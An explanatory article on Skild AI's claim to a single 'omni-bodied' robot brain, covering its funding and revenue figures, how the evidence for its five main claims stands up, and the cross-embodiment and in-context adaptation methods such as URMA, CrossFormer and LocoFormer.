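# Skild AI's "omni-bodied" robot brain and learning from human video: how the approach works and what evidence supports it

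## What Skild AI announced in January 2026

Skild AI is a Pittsburgh company that develops software for controlling robots. Its main product, the Skild Brain, is a robot foundation model, a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then use or adapt for many robot tasks. Most robot controllers fit one machine and one job. Skild wants a single model for four-legged robots, humanoids, arms on a table and arms on a moving base, and it calls such a model "omni-bodied". Deepak Pathak, the chief executive, and Abhinav Gupta, the president, founded the company in 2023. Both are faculty members at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the Pittsburgh broadcaster WPXI.

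On 14 January 2026 Skild AI announced in a press release that it had raised close to $1.4 billion at a valuation of more than $14 billion. The Japanese investment group SoftBank led the round. Other investors included the venture arm of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Macquarie Capital, Jeff Bezos's investment firm, Samsung and LG. Investors had valued Skild at $1.5 billion when it raised $300 million in 2024, and at less than a third of the new figure seven months before this round, according to Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026).

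How much Skild had sold by then is unclear, because sources describe the revenue figure differently. In the press release, the company said it had grown from "zero to about $30M revenue" within a few months of 2025. Skild AI's *Announcing Series C* (2026), a blog post published the same day, called the sum "live revenue", and SiliconANGLE's *Robot software startup Skild AI raises $1.4B round backed by Nvidia* (2026) called it annualized revenue. An annualized figure is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a young company can pass $30 million on that measure after billing a fraction of it. By September 2026 the run rate had reached $100 million, according to Popa's *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* (2026). Skild said it was deploying the software in inspection, delivery, warehouses, factories, data centres and construction, with private homes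 to come later.

Skild also promised less in its press release of 14 January than in its blog post of the same day. It wrote in the press release that its model "will eventually be able to operate" any machine that can move, and in the blog post that the model "will operate it".

### How a robot learns to load a dishwasher

Loading a dishwasher is one of the chores in Skild's pitch. To put a plate in the rack, a robot arm needs a program that turns readings from cameras and joint sensors into the arm's next movement, many times a second. Roboticists call that program the policy. The classical way to build one is by hand, from equations for the arm's geometry and for the contact between gripper and plate. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, argues that errors compound from one hand-built module to the next and that the simplified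 physics works poorly in a place as untidy as a house. The alternative is to train a neural network as the policy.

The most direct training method is imitation. A person steers the arm through the job, often with a virtual-reality controller, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the commands. The steering is known as teleoperation. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, until its output comes close to what the person did. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, training tries to make this quantity small:

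‖π(o_t) − a_t‖²

Here o_t denotes the sensor readings at moment t, a_t the movement the person made, and π(o_t) the movement the policy would have made. A known weakness of the formula is that it can average different demonstrations into a movement nobody made. If one operator swings the plate in from the left and another from the right, the movement with the smallest average error runs down the middle and may hit the rack.

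Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*, trained a Fourier GR-1 humanoid robot, mounted on a fixed shelf, to do almost exactly this chore. The robot had to pick a plate off a table, pass it from one hand to the other and slot it into the rack. They recorded 100 demonstrations and trained a choice policy, which outputs five candidate movements and predicts the error of each. The robot carries out the candidate with the lowest predicted error instead of averaging them. In ten trials, it managed the pickup ten times, the handover nine times and the insertion seven times. Plain behaviour cloning managed nine, seven and five, but with only ten trials the difference could easily be luck. More tellingly, the choice policy made only five insertions in ten with a green plate, after training on pink, blue and brown ones, and four when the plate was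 slightly outside the area covered by the demonstrations.

A robot can learn one narrow task by imitation from a few dozen demonstrations, but learning a broad range of tasks can take far more. Cadene and colleagues report good single-task policies from as few as 50 recorded runs, though users have to retrain these policies whenever conditions change. For RT-1, a broader robot model, researchers spent 17 months gathering about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots. He and Xu (2026) cite this example in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works.

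Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations. The policy tries movements, a scoring rule assigns rewards, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. For the dishwasher, the rule might give a point when the plate stands in the rack and deduct something for a hard knock. Formally, training maximises the expected value of Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, weights earlier rewards more heavily. An untrained policy moves almost at random and would break a lot of plates, so developers usually train it in a physics simulator. Simulation is also fast. In 2022 work cited by He and Xu, Rudin and colleagues ran thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot in parallel, trained a walking policy for flat ground in under four minutes, and then used it on the real robot.

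No simulator matches a real kitchen exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. Developers therefore deliberately vary the simulation, a technique called domain randomization. In one practice run the plate is heavy and the rack slippery; in the next the light comes from the other side and the motors respond late. A policy that handles the whole range has a fair chance of working in the real kitchen, which is in effect one more variation. He and Xu trace the visual form of the idea to Tobin and colleagues, who in 2017 trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Randomization alone is not always enough. Working on a walking robot, Tan and colleagues found in 2018 that they first had to model the motors better, and could then randomize what they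 were still unsure of.

Much recent work uses vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue plate in the lower rack", and output robot actions. Developers typically start with a network trained on web images and text, train it further on teleoperated demonstrations, and sometimes finish with reinforcement learning. The web data teaches the network what a "plate" looks like, but far less about how hard to grip one. He and Xu find that web knowledge carries over best to recognising objects and interpreting language, and worst to dynamics, contact and low-level control. Skild AI made a similar criticism more harshly in *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025), accusing competitors of taking a vision-language model, adding less than 1 percent of real robot data and presenting the result as a robotics foundation model.

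Whatever its starting point, a general model usually needs some extra training for a specific job, say on a few dozen demonstrations with one particular dishwasher. This is called fine-tuning, or post-training, and it changes the model's weights, while in-context learning leaves them fixed. Suppose the pads on the gripper wear smooth and plates begin to slip. To fine-tune, someone records new demonstrations, trains the network on them and loads the new version onto the robot. A policy capable of in-context learning instead receives a record of its recent commands and their results, along with the current camera image. If it was trained on thousands of simulated grippers with good or poor grip, a record of slipping plates will lead it to grip more firmly within seconds, using the same weights. The record serves the same purpose as a chatbot's prompt. He and Xu point to a 2024 result by Radosavovic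 and colleagues, whose policy walked the humanoid robot Digit outdoors and handled disturbances in this way.

In a zero-shot test, the policy has had no training on the robot or task in question and no practice beforehand. If an arm is tested in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, its first attempt with a plate counts. The policy may still adjust in context during the test. "Zero-shot" refers only to the effort spent adapting to the new setting, and as He and Xu note, the earlier training still takes resources.

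### The five claims

Skild's announcements run several ideas together. They separate into five claims, and any one of them could hold up while the others fail:

1. One model controls many kinds of robot body.
2. The model adapts to a new or damaged body without retraining.
3. It learns new skills from video of people plus less than an hour of robot data.
4. Simulation and video can replace most teleoperation.
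5. Every deployment improves the model that all the robots share.

Press coverage in January mostly relayed these claims. The Robot Report's *Skild AI raises $1.4B to build ‘omni-bodied’ robot brain* (2026), for example, attributes its claims about the capabilities to the company throughout. Skild's own material ranged from a research paper to a sentence in a press statement.

He and Xu have a scale that helps tell such material apart. At the lowest grade, E0, a system performs the task and its makers report no comparison. At E3, the compared conditions differ only in the thing under test. For the dishwasher arm, that could mean comparing the same policy with and without training on human video, using the same number of robot demonstrations. E4 also requires the number of trials or training runs and the spread of the results. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers, placing 145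 at E3 or E4 and only one at E0. A company's demonstration video without a comparison belongs at E0, because it can show that a feat is possible but not how often it succeeds.

Adaptation to a new or damaged body was the best documented ability. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), a paper from Skild, measured it and compared the results with other methods, but only on walking and rolling robots. A companion blog post, Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), has videos of robots with stilts, jammed wheels and shortened legs. Skild's January press release described the ability as a general property of the Skild Brain and called the model's in-context learning a breakthrough never before seen in robotics. Digit had adapted in context in 2024, though to disturbances and not to a change of body. For the dishwasher arm, the same ability would mean coping immediately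 with a seized wrist joint. The LocoFormer experiments include no such task.

The paper is also relevant to the claim that one model controls many bodies, but again only for walking and rolling. For everything else, Skild had offered only posts and videos. According to WPXI, a July 2025 video shows robots crossing steep woodland full of debris, sorting dishes while people interfere, and regaining balance after a roundhouse kick. The following week the company published *One Model, Any Scenario* (2025), in which a single network uses camera images to guide a humanoid up stairs and over obstacles. That post contains no success rates and covers only one type of body.

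It is also somewhat unclear what "one model" means. In a July 2025 Skild AI press release, Gupta said the same brain "can be adapted to different tasks and different robot morphologies", or body shapes. In the same release, the company described its model as "fine-tuned and distilled" for deployment. Distilling a model means training a second, usually smaller, network to reproduce its behaviour. Identical weights may run both the dishwasher arm and the four-legged inspection robot, or Skild may start with a common model and derive a separate version for each customer. A video of each robot at work is consistent with either, and both would be useful products, but only the first would literally be one model controlling many bodies.

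Skild AI's January claims about learning from human video come from one blog post, *Learning by watching human videos* (2026), published two days before the funding announcement. In it, Skild acknowledged two obstacles, that video does not record forces or touch and that a human hand moves differently from a robot's gripper, a mismatch roboticists call the embodiment gap. Skild says it fine-tunes its model to perform new skills "by watching videos alone", though it also uses less than an hour of robot data. The post's text gives no success rates or number of trials, and it doesn't specify what the robot data contains. This matters because an hour of the arm loading plates would include a fair number of demonstrations of the task itself, whereas with an hour of unrelated movement the model would have to learn much more from the video. According to NVIDIA, a Skild investor, the S1 model that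 Skild released in August 2026 takes a video as its prompt and doesn't need a new training run for each task.

Skild had published an argument, but no experiment, to support its claim that simulation and video can replace most teleoperation. The company holds that a real foundation model needs trillions of examples. In a footnote to its July 2025 post, it estimates that recording 100 trillion movements would take years even if everyone on Earth collected data. Split among eight billion people, that is 12,500 recordings each, or more than three years at ten a day. Skild also objects that teleoperation only happens where there is already a robot, often in a laboratory, so the recordings miss most of the variety in real kitchens. It therefore plans to pretrain on simulation and internet video.

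Skild still plans to use teleoperation. In its funding post, it called teleoperation "the richest form of data" and listed it, along with data from deployed robots, as material for post-training. The claim is therefore about the proportions of each kind of data. Skild gave rough figures for the pretraining, trillions of simulated experiences and billions of videos of human action, but none for the teleoperation. One could test the claim by comparing how many hours of teleoperation the dishwasher arm needs to reach a given success rate with and without the pretraining.

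The idea that every deployment improves the shared model rested on a press statement and the funding post. Pathak described a "continuous data flywheel" in which working robots produce data that improves the model, and the improved model goes out to more robots. Pathak introduced this with "we believe", and said it would hold "no matter what the hardware or task". The blog post described the flywheel as already operating but gave no measurement of its effect. A direct test would compare a copy of the model saved before a deployment with a version trained further on, for example, six months of data from warehouse robots, and measure which gets more plates into the rack.

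## What "omni-bodied" means, and how one network can fit many bodies

Skild AI calls a model omni-bodied if it controls "all bodies", rather than one body or "a few bodies (cross-embodied)". Nobody can test a model on all bodies, so the term needs a narrower definition that experiments can test.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), a study of walking robots, provides most of what is needed to define "omni-bodied". It describes a body by its joint topology (how many joints it has and how they connect), the shape and size of its parts, and other properties such as how far each joint can turn. Motors, mass and sensors matter too. A policy is omni-bodied over a range of bodies if one set of weights, fixed in advance, controls every body in that range, including bodies that never appeared in training. Anyone who claims this has to say which range they mean and how good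 the control is, since a policy could control a hundred robots badly. A natural comparison for each body is a controller trained for that body alone.

A single-robot controller fails this definition because its θ fits one machine. Cross-embodiment training gives one θ for several machines, but that alone doesn't show that θ works on machines outside the training set. In *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning*, for instance, Suzuki, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on two arms with different numbers of joints, the Franka Panda and the SO101, and tested it on the same two arms. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* falls in between, since it reports a single policy that works across a wide range of robot designs, all of them humanoid.

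A company can also fine-tune one base model separately for each robot, producing θ₁ for the first and θ₂ for the second. According to Suzuki and colleagues, developers often do this to get good performance from a vision-language-action model on a new robot, and sometimes they also replace the part of the network that outputs movements. The result may work very well, but each new body requires another round of training.

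Software that can be installed on many machines has a weaker property still, because those machines need not share the same weights θ. In a press release of 16 March, Skild AI (2026) announced that it would deploy its "omni-bodied robot brain" with the robot makers ABB Robotics and Universal Robots. The announcement leaves open whether the two makers' arms will run the same weights.

### Four hard cases

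Suppose a quadruped loses a lower leg. Its topology and geometry have changed, so under the definition it is a new body, even though it is the same machine. In one respect this is harder to handle than a new robot with accurate specifications, because the damaged robot's specification file still lists joints it no longer has. Any policy that relies on that file will have incorrect inputs. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary wear and tear, which is one reason their LocoFormer policy receives no description of the body.

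An arm with a new gripper is also a new body, but how much it differs from the old one depends on the commands the gripper takes. If the gripper takes one number, from open to closed, swapping it for another two-fingered gripper leaves the policy's inputs and outputs in the same format, though the fingertips will be in a slightly different place and may grip differently. Swapping it for a robotic hand is a much bigger change. The three hands in *GOTT* (2026), a study of object handling, have 12, 16 and 22 joints. "Works with a new gripper" can therefore be quite weak or fairly strong evidence for an omni-bodied model, depending on the gripper.

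In *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning*, Doshi, Walke and colleagues (2024) flew a small Tello quadcopter with a policy called CrossFormer, whose training data contained no quadcopters. The policy only chose points to head for on a flat plane, as it does for a wheeled robot, while the drone kept a constant height. It sent no commands to the rotors. The team tried this in only three places, once in each. A model that only gives directions can serve any machine that already has its own controller for moving, so it is much easier for such a model to be "omni-bodied" than for one that sets joint angles and motor torques.

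Skild AI also counts people among the bodies its model learns from. In its July 2025 post on the general-purpose robotic brain, it includes human data in the training set "since humans are also a form of robot". The description fits in that a person has joints, limb lengths and ranges of motion, but the model never has to control a human body. *Human2LocoMan* (2025) shows one way to build a network that learns from both people and robots. They share its central part, and each body has its own input and output modules. When the researchers move from human data to a robot, they keep the central part and start the modules afresh.

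### Why bodies don't fit, and one long list of joints

The first layer of an ordinary neural network multiplies its input by a fixed-size grid of weights, so it accepts only a fixed number of inputs. A walking policy might read three numbers for each joint: its angle, its speed and the last command it received. The Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree, has 12 joints and would supply 36 numbers. Unitree's H1 humanoid, in a version with 19 controlled joints, would supply 57. The number of outputs is also fixed, but the Go2 needs 12 commands and the H1 needs 19.

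Filling the shorter input with zeros makes the lengths match, but the same position can still mean different things on different robots. The seventh number might describe a hip on one robot and an elbow on the other, and the network would apply the same weights to both. Robots also have different sensors. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, removed foot-contact readings from their policy because many of their 50 robots had no such sensor. CrossFormer's arms and wheeled robots have cameras in different places and take commands at different rates.

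A common solution is to give each joint a permanent slot in one long list. Every robot fills the slots for the joints it has and leaves the others empty. Liu and colleagues use a list like this for LocoFormer. The policy outputs a target position for every slot, and each robot's software selects the targets that correspond to real motors.

The H1 and the Go2 can share a list of 19 slots if the designer treats the quadruped's hind legs as legs and its front legs as arms:

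| Slots in the shared list | H1 fills | Go2 fills | Empty on the Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right leg: hip yaw, hip roll, hip pitch, knee, ankle | 10 | 6 (hind legs) | hip yaw and ankle, both sides |
| Waist | 1 | 0 | waist |
| Left and right arm: shoulder pitch, shoulder roll, shoulder yaw, elbow | 8 | 6 (front legs) | shoulder yaw, both sides |
| Total | 19 | 12 | 7 |

Software then has to translate between each robot's own numbering and the list. *GOTT* does this for robotic hands with two small tables per robot. One gives the slot m(i) for the robot's joint i, and the other gives a sign s_i, either +1 or −1, for joints that count in the opposite direction. If q_i is the robot's own reading and u the shared list, then

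u_m(i) = s_i · q_i

and the same rule run backwards turns the policy's output into motor commands. The sign matters for the knees in the example. The H1's knee folds the lower leg backwards and the Go2's folds it forwards. With s = −1 for the Go2, a reading of −1.5 radians goes into the knee slot as +1.5, and a positive number means "bent" on both robots.

Empty slots contain zero, but zero is also a valid joint angle, so the software keeps a mask, a second list with a 1 for every real joint and a 0 for every missing one. *GOTT* feeds the mask to the policy along with the readings. *τ0-VLA* (2026), a robot model with a 40-slot list, also uses a mask in training, so that outputs in empty slots don't count toward the network's error. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), which uses 72 slots, adds the rule that a missing joint's slot stays empty. If later joints moved up to fill the gap, one missing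 joint would change the meaning of every slot after it.

The list lets one network fit both bodies, but the designer has to decide in advance which joints correspond. In the example above, all 12 of the Go2's joints share a slot with a joint on the H1. A designer who thinks front legs have little in common with arms could give the front legs six slots of their own. The list would then have 25 slots, and the two robots would share only six, for the hips and knees of the hind legs. Which list works better depends on whether learning to swing an arm helps the network swing a front leg, and finding that out takes an experiment.

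A list also has a fixed number of slots, so some bodies won't fit. *ZimaBlue* (2026) has 100 slots, including 23 for the joints of each hand, but none for most of a six-legged robot's legs. Liu and colleagues made their list long enough for "the majority of contemporary legged robots". That is sensible engineering, but it falls short of "all bodies" before training starts.

### Describing each joint instead

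Another approach drops the slots and gives the network a description of every joint. *One Policy to Run Them All* (Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known such design for walking robots, the Unified Robot Morphology Architecture (URMA). For each joint j, the policy receives changing readings o_j (angle, speed and previous command) and a description d_j that stays fixed during a run. The description includes the joint's position on the body, axis of rotation, torque and speed limits, friction and range, plus the robot's overall mass and dimensions.

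URMA has to turn any number of joints into a summary of fixed length. In the simplified form that *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* gives, the encoding is:

α_j = exp(f_φ(d_j)/τ) / Σ exp(f_φ(d_j)/τ)

z_j = α_j × f_ψ(o_j)

z_joints = Σ_j z_j

Here f_φ and f_ψ are small neural networks. The first turns the description of a joint into a list of scores, one for each position in the summary. Dividing by the sum over all those positions (a softmax) turns the scores into weights α_j that add up to 1. The second network turns the joint's readings into a list of the same length, which is multiplied by the weights position by position. The description therefore determines where in the summary a joint's readings end up. The temperature τ, which the network learns, controls how concentrated the weights are. When τ is close to zero, nearly all the weight for a joint falls on one position.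 The last line adds up the results for all the joints.

Suppose a robot has two joints and the summary has three positions. The knee has weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and encoded readings (2, 1, 3), while the ankle has weights (0, 0.1, 0.9) and encoded readings (1, 1, 2), with tiny weights rounded to zero. Multiplying each reading by its weight gives (1.8, 0.1, 0) for the knee and (0, 0.1, 1.8) for the ankle, and adding these gives the summary, (1.8, 0.2, 1.8). A robot with 19 joints would also produce three numbers, and the order of its joints wouldn't affect the sum. Real summaries are much longer, because the joints would be hard to tell apart in so few numbers.

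A core network h combines this summary with readings that every robot has, o_g, such as the direction of gravity and the speed the operator wants. Decoding then produces one command per joint:

z_action = h(o_g, z_joints)

a_j = μ_ν(g_ω(d_j), z_action, z_j)

The vector z_action is a general plan for the whole body at that instant. The network g_ω encodes each joint's description a second time, this time for output, and μ_ν combines it with the plan and the joint's own contribution z_j to give the command a_j. The software runs this last step 12 times for the Go2 and 19 times for the H1, with the same weights each time. Bohlinger and colleagues multiply each command by a scaling factor and add it to the joint's normal standing angle, which gives the motor a new target 50 times a second. In a 2025 version, Bohlinger and Peters simplified the decoder to μ_j = z_action · α_j, so that the network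 reads each joint's command from the same vector positions it used to store that joint's readings.

Bohlinger and colleagues trained URMA on 16 simulated robots and compared it with two alternatives. The first padded every robot's data with zeros and added a label identifying the robot, and it did noticeably worse. The second had separate input and output layers for quadrupeds, for humanoids and bipeds, and for a six-legged robot. It learned faster at first, but URMA ended up ahead. URMA and the second alternative both worked well on the Unitree A1, an ordinary quadruped kept out of training. On the Silver Badger, a quadruped with an extra joint in its spine, only URMA reached a good gait after some further training.

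This is good evidence for describing joints, but beating zero-padding doesn't show that describing them is better than using a careful shared list. In the zero-padding baseline, the same position could mean different joints on different robots, which a careful list prevents. The alternative with separate layers came closer to such a list, since it put the joints of similar robots in the same order and set missing ones to zero. It did well until a robot had a joint that nobody had planned for. URMA's main drawback is that someone has to supply an accurate description, and even then unfamiliar bodies can be difficult. When Bohlinger and Peters left the H1 out of training, their policy wasn't stable enough to try on the real robot.

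For arms and hands, the evidence is newer and more mixed. Suzuki and colleagues gave π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, descriptions of the robot's joints and information about which ones connect. Average success on three simulated tasks with the Franka arm rose from 19.7 to 47.4 percent, but success on one of the three fell from 18.3 to 5.7 percent. The experiment used only one robot, so it can't show that descriptions help with new ones.

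### Separate outputs, or shared gripper positions

CrossFormer, the policy that steered the drone, avoids the mismatch by having several outputs. All robots share a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, which turns camera images and joint readings into an internal summary. An output layer, or head, for the relevant class of robot then produces the movement. There are four:

- seven numbers for a single arm
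- two for a robot that drives to a point
- 14 for a pair of arms
- 12 for a quadruped's legs

The network has about 130 million weights, which is small by current standards. Doshi and colleagues trained it on 900,000 recorded runs from 20 kinds of robot, which made it one of the broadest demonstrations of its time.

CrossFormer averaged 73 percent across the robots tested, against 67 percent for the same kind of network trained on each robot's data alone. The best earlier method for each robot averaged 51 percent, but that average excludes the quadruped, for which Doshi and colleagues had no suitable earlier method. The averages also rest on fairly few trials, such as six locations for the wheeled robot. It's reasonable to conclude that training on all the data at once did no harm, but the six-point gap doesn't really show whether walking data helped the arms or arm data helped walking.

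Another weakness of heads is that each one learns only from its own class of robots, so a body of a new class needs a new head and new training. The drone worked because it could use an existing head. Under some simplifying assumptions, Bohlinger and colleagues derive bounds on the error of networks with and without separate heads. With M robots and n samples from each, the bound for a fully shared network shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nM). For a network with one head per robot, the part of the bound due to the heads shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With 16 robots, full sharing makes that part four times smaller.

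Arms with different joints can also share a network that outputs where the gripper should go instead of commanding the joints. Each arm's own software then works out the joint angles that put the gripper there, a calculation called inverse kinematics. This lets the network use recordings from a six-joint arm directly when learning to control a seven-joint arm, and vice versa. CrossFormer's seven numbers for a single arm specify how the gripper should move and turn, and whether it should open or close. *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026) reserves ten slots for each hand or gripper, with three for its position, six for its orientation and one spare.

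But a gripper position doesn't describe the rest of the arm. A seven-joint arm can usually hold its gripper in one place with its elbow in many positions, and in some of them the arm may hit a shelf. A position that one arm reaches easily may be out of range for another. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that two robots with the same goal may need different grasps and paths, which a shared target cannot specify.

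OmniAct combines several of these ideas. It uses a list of 12 slots, padded at the front so that the gripper always occupies the last positions. Each slot also includes a description of the joint and its current position relative to each camera, so the network can relate the elbow to the shelf in the same picture. It outputs both joint movements and gripper positions. In simulation, with arms and scenes it had not trained on, it succeeded in 63.0 percent of 2,000 attempts, compared with 57.9 percent for the best competing method. On a real arm it had never trained on, it completed 13 of 20 pick-and-place attempts, while a competitor that had trained on that type of arm completed seven.

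This is probably the closest published match to an omni-bodied model for manipulation, but it covers only single arms with a gripper. Some recent models for more varied robots leave part of the body out of the shared list. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), for example, puts the hands of Unitree's G1 humanoid in shared slots but represents the robot's body motion with a separate code of 64 numbers.

### The two levels of the Skild Brain

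Skild AI has published only an outline of its own solution. Its July 2025 post describes two policies. The upper one runs at a low frequency and handles manipulation and navigation. Its output goes to the lower one, which runs at a high frequency and produces "precise joint angles and motor torques". NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* gives "pick up that cup" as an example of an upper-level decision. For the dishwasher, the upper policy might set where the plate should go next, while the lower one keeps correcting the arm on the way there.

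This division suits a company that wants to control many robot bodies. Deciding which slot in the dish rack is free requires vision and some understanding of dishes, but hardly depends on how many joints the arm has. Balance and motor torques depend heavily on the body, but a simulator can easily produce practice data for them. The split may also make human video more useful, since the upper policy doesn't need the force data that video lacks.

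The post doesn't specify what passes between the two levels, so it's unclear whether the Skild Brain gains these advantages. One network could serve many robots with few changes if the upper policy sends gripper positions and walking directions. But if it sends commands specific to each body, the upper policy also has to handle the differences in joints between robots. Skild also doesn't give frequencies or network sizes, or say whether each level is a single network for all robots. LocoFormer could fill the lower role for legs, since it takes a desired speed and outputs joint positions, but Skild hasn't said that it does.

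### Is it one model?

Two networks trained to work together can reasonably count as one model. It is harder to tell whether the same weights run on different robots and do different kinds of work, and Skild offers separate pieces of evidence for this.

Skild AI reports that "the same model without any fine-tuning" controlled all the robots in its September 2025 demonstrations of walking and rolling. For manipulation, *Introducing S1*, Skild's August 2026 post about its model that learns tasks from a video prompt, states that "one set of weights produced every example shown in this blog", but all the S1 results involve manipulation. The post treats LocoFormer as earlier work, from which Skild has been "transferring our lessons learned" to manipulation. That doesn't imply that S1 uses LocoFormer's weights, and nothing in the post suggests that S1 can make a quadruped walk. The post also doesn't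 mention soccer, which Skild has reported separately. As of early December 2026, Skild does not appear to have published a result in which one set of weights handles locomotion, manipulation and soccer. NVIDIA writes that Skild trains in simulation on humanoids, quadrupeds and arms, but this describes the training data, not a test.

Even within manipulation, it is unclear how many bodies S1 has controlled. The post breaks success rates down by whether S1 had trained on the task, by hours of training data and by how much the scene had changed, but not by robot, and its text names no robots. One test forces half of the movements onto "the opposite arm", so the robot in that test had two arms. All the published success rates could come from one type of two-armed robot or from many types.

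The strict version of the claim is plausible. In 2024, CrossFormer controlled arms, a wheeled robot and a quadruped with one set of weights, on a tiny fraction of Skild's budget. Skild may well have a model that does this better. Its July 2025 mention of fine-tuning and distillation suggests that it may also give customers specialised copies. That practice could have changed since then, because Skild advertises S1 as needing no fine-tuning and says that commercial partners already use it. Skild doesn't say whether those partners all run the same weights.

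For a customer with one kind of robot and a fixed job, this hardly matters, since a specialised copy may be cheaper to run and just as reliable. It matters more when the body changes. If Skild needs a separate copy for each type of robot, a customer who buys a different arm has to wait for another round of training. If a motor fails during a shift, there is no time for more training, so the weights already on the robot have to control it in its damaged state.

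## How a controller adapts to a body it has never met

When a motor fails, the robot's specification file no longer matches its body, and the best evidence about the body is how it now moves. LocoFormer, a policy that Liu and colleagues presented at the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning, is built to use that evidence. It controls legged and wheeled robots without being given any description of them.

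LocoFormer adapts in context, using a record of its recent sensor readings and commands. If it commands the wheels to turn and the robot doesn't move, the wheels are probably stuck, and a policy trained on similar records can make the robot step instead.

Ordinary walking policies also use a record like this, but according to Liu and colleagues it usually covers only a few hundred milliseconds. That is enough for a controller that always runs on the same robot and only has to cope with changes such as a slippery floor, but it wasn't enough for the far wider range of robots they wanted one policy to control. They therefore lengthened the memory and trained the policy over several attempts on each body, so that it could use a fall in one attempt to do better in the next.

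### Several attempts on the same body

The training method comes from *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016). Ordinary reinforcement learning is slow because it changes a network's weights a little at a time over a huge number of attempts. Duan and colleagues used it to train a network that could then learn quickly without changing its weights, by storing its observations in memory. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning.

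One test was a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The network had to try the machines, work out which paid best and keep playing it. With ten machines and 100 pulls, it earned 83.5 on average. Random choice earned 49.9, and the Gittins index, a strategy designed for this kind of problem, earned 82.8. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7.

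LocoFormer applies the same idea to robot bodies. A *trial* is one run from a starting position, and an *episode* is a series of trials on the same body. (Duan and colleagues use the two words the other way round.) The policy's memory carries over from trial to trial, and training maximises the reward from the whole episode:

J(π) = E[ Σ_i Σ_t γ^(t + H_{i−1}) · R_M(s_t, a_t) ]

M is a body drawn at random, i counts the trials from 1 to k, and t counts the time steps within a trial. R_M(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t. H_{i−1} is the number of steps in earlier trials, so the discount γ continues across trials. E is the average over bodies, numbers of trials and runs. Since k is random and can be 1, the policy also has to do well when it gets only one trial.

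A simplified example shows why the sum over trials matters. Suppose a two-legged robot is equally likely to have ankle motors or not, and the policy can't tell which. A cautious shuffle scores 6 points on either body. Each body also has a walking gait that scores 10 on it and 0 on the other. If training counts a single trial, the shuffle is better, because guessing a gait scores only 5 on average. Over three trials with memory, the policy can guess in the first, see whether the robot falls, and use the right gait in the other two. That scores 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 on average, against 18 for shuffling three times. Discounting makes the later trials count for less, but guessing a gait first can still give the higher total.

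Nobody has to program this exploration. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, in its account of RL², that maximising reward over several attempts implicitly requires the policy to explore early, because what it learns raises later rewards. The network of Duan and colleagues also received its rewards as an input. LocoFormer's policy, as formally described, receives only past states and actions, which is convenient on a real robot, where no simulator computes rewards.

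For training, Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed number of trials with a time budget. The policy got a random number of seconds in which it could fall and restart as often as necessary, followed by a final trial. They kept the trials and budgets short at first to concentrate on learning to adapt, then lengthened both to prepare for real robots.

The controller learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO runs the current policy, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those more likely. It also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, typically around 20 percent, because a large change based on a few lucky runs could ruin a policy that already works. The rewards were fairly conventional, with points for matching the commanded speed and turning rate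 and for staying "alive", and penalties for bouncing, jerky joint movements and high torque.

### A hundred thousand generated robots

The training robots existed only in simulation. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that generated about 100,000 quadrupeds, bipeds, and wheeled versions of both. It varied which joints each robot had, their order and limits, and the robot's mass and centre of mass. They also randomized the physics over a much wider range than usual, including how strongly the motors responded to commands. All the robots shared one long list of joints, so the same network could control them.

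Skild AI describes the training as about a millennium of simulated time. If that means a thousand years split evenly among the robots, each got about three and a half days.

The generator followed the common design principles of existing robots without copying the exact measurements of any commercial one. This helps the controller on the robots people use, but it limits what the tests can show about unusual bodies.

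Liu and colleagues explain on their project page that a robot kept the same body and physical properties throughout each training episode. The policy therefore practiced working out an unknown body from the start of an episode, but not adapting to a leg that changed halfway through a walk. The researchers give this as one reason LocoFormer sometimes fails to adapt in time after a sudden change. The paper mentions "heavy online perturbations" in training without listing them, so the robots did experience some kind of disturbance while moving.

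### How far back the memory reaches

LocoFormer runs at 50 steps a second, so five seconds of experience is 250 steps. An ordinary transformer compares every step with every earlier one, so doubling the history roughly quadruples the computation. Liu and colleagues used Transformer-XL, a version designed for long sequences. It cuts the history into segments and saves the network's internal results from the previous segment instead of recalculating them.

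The network has several layers, each working on the results of the one below. While processing the current segment, the first layer can also look at the previous segment. The second layer looks at the first layer's results for that previous segment, and these already contain information from the segment before it. Each further layer reaches one segment further back. Liu and colleagues give an example with six layers and segments of 128 steps:

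(6 + 1) × 128 = 896 steps

896 ÷ 50 ≈ 18 seconds

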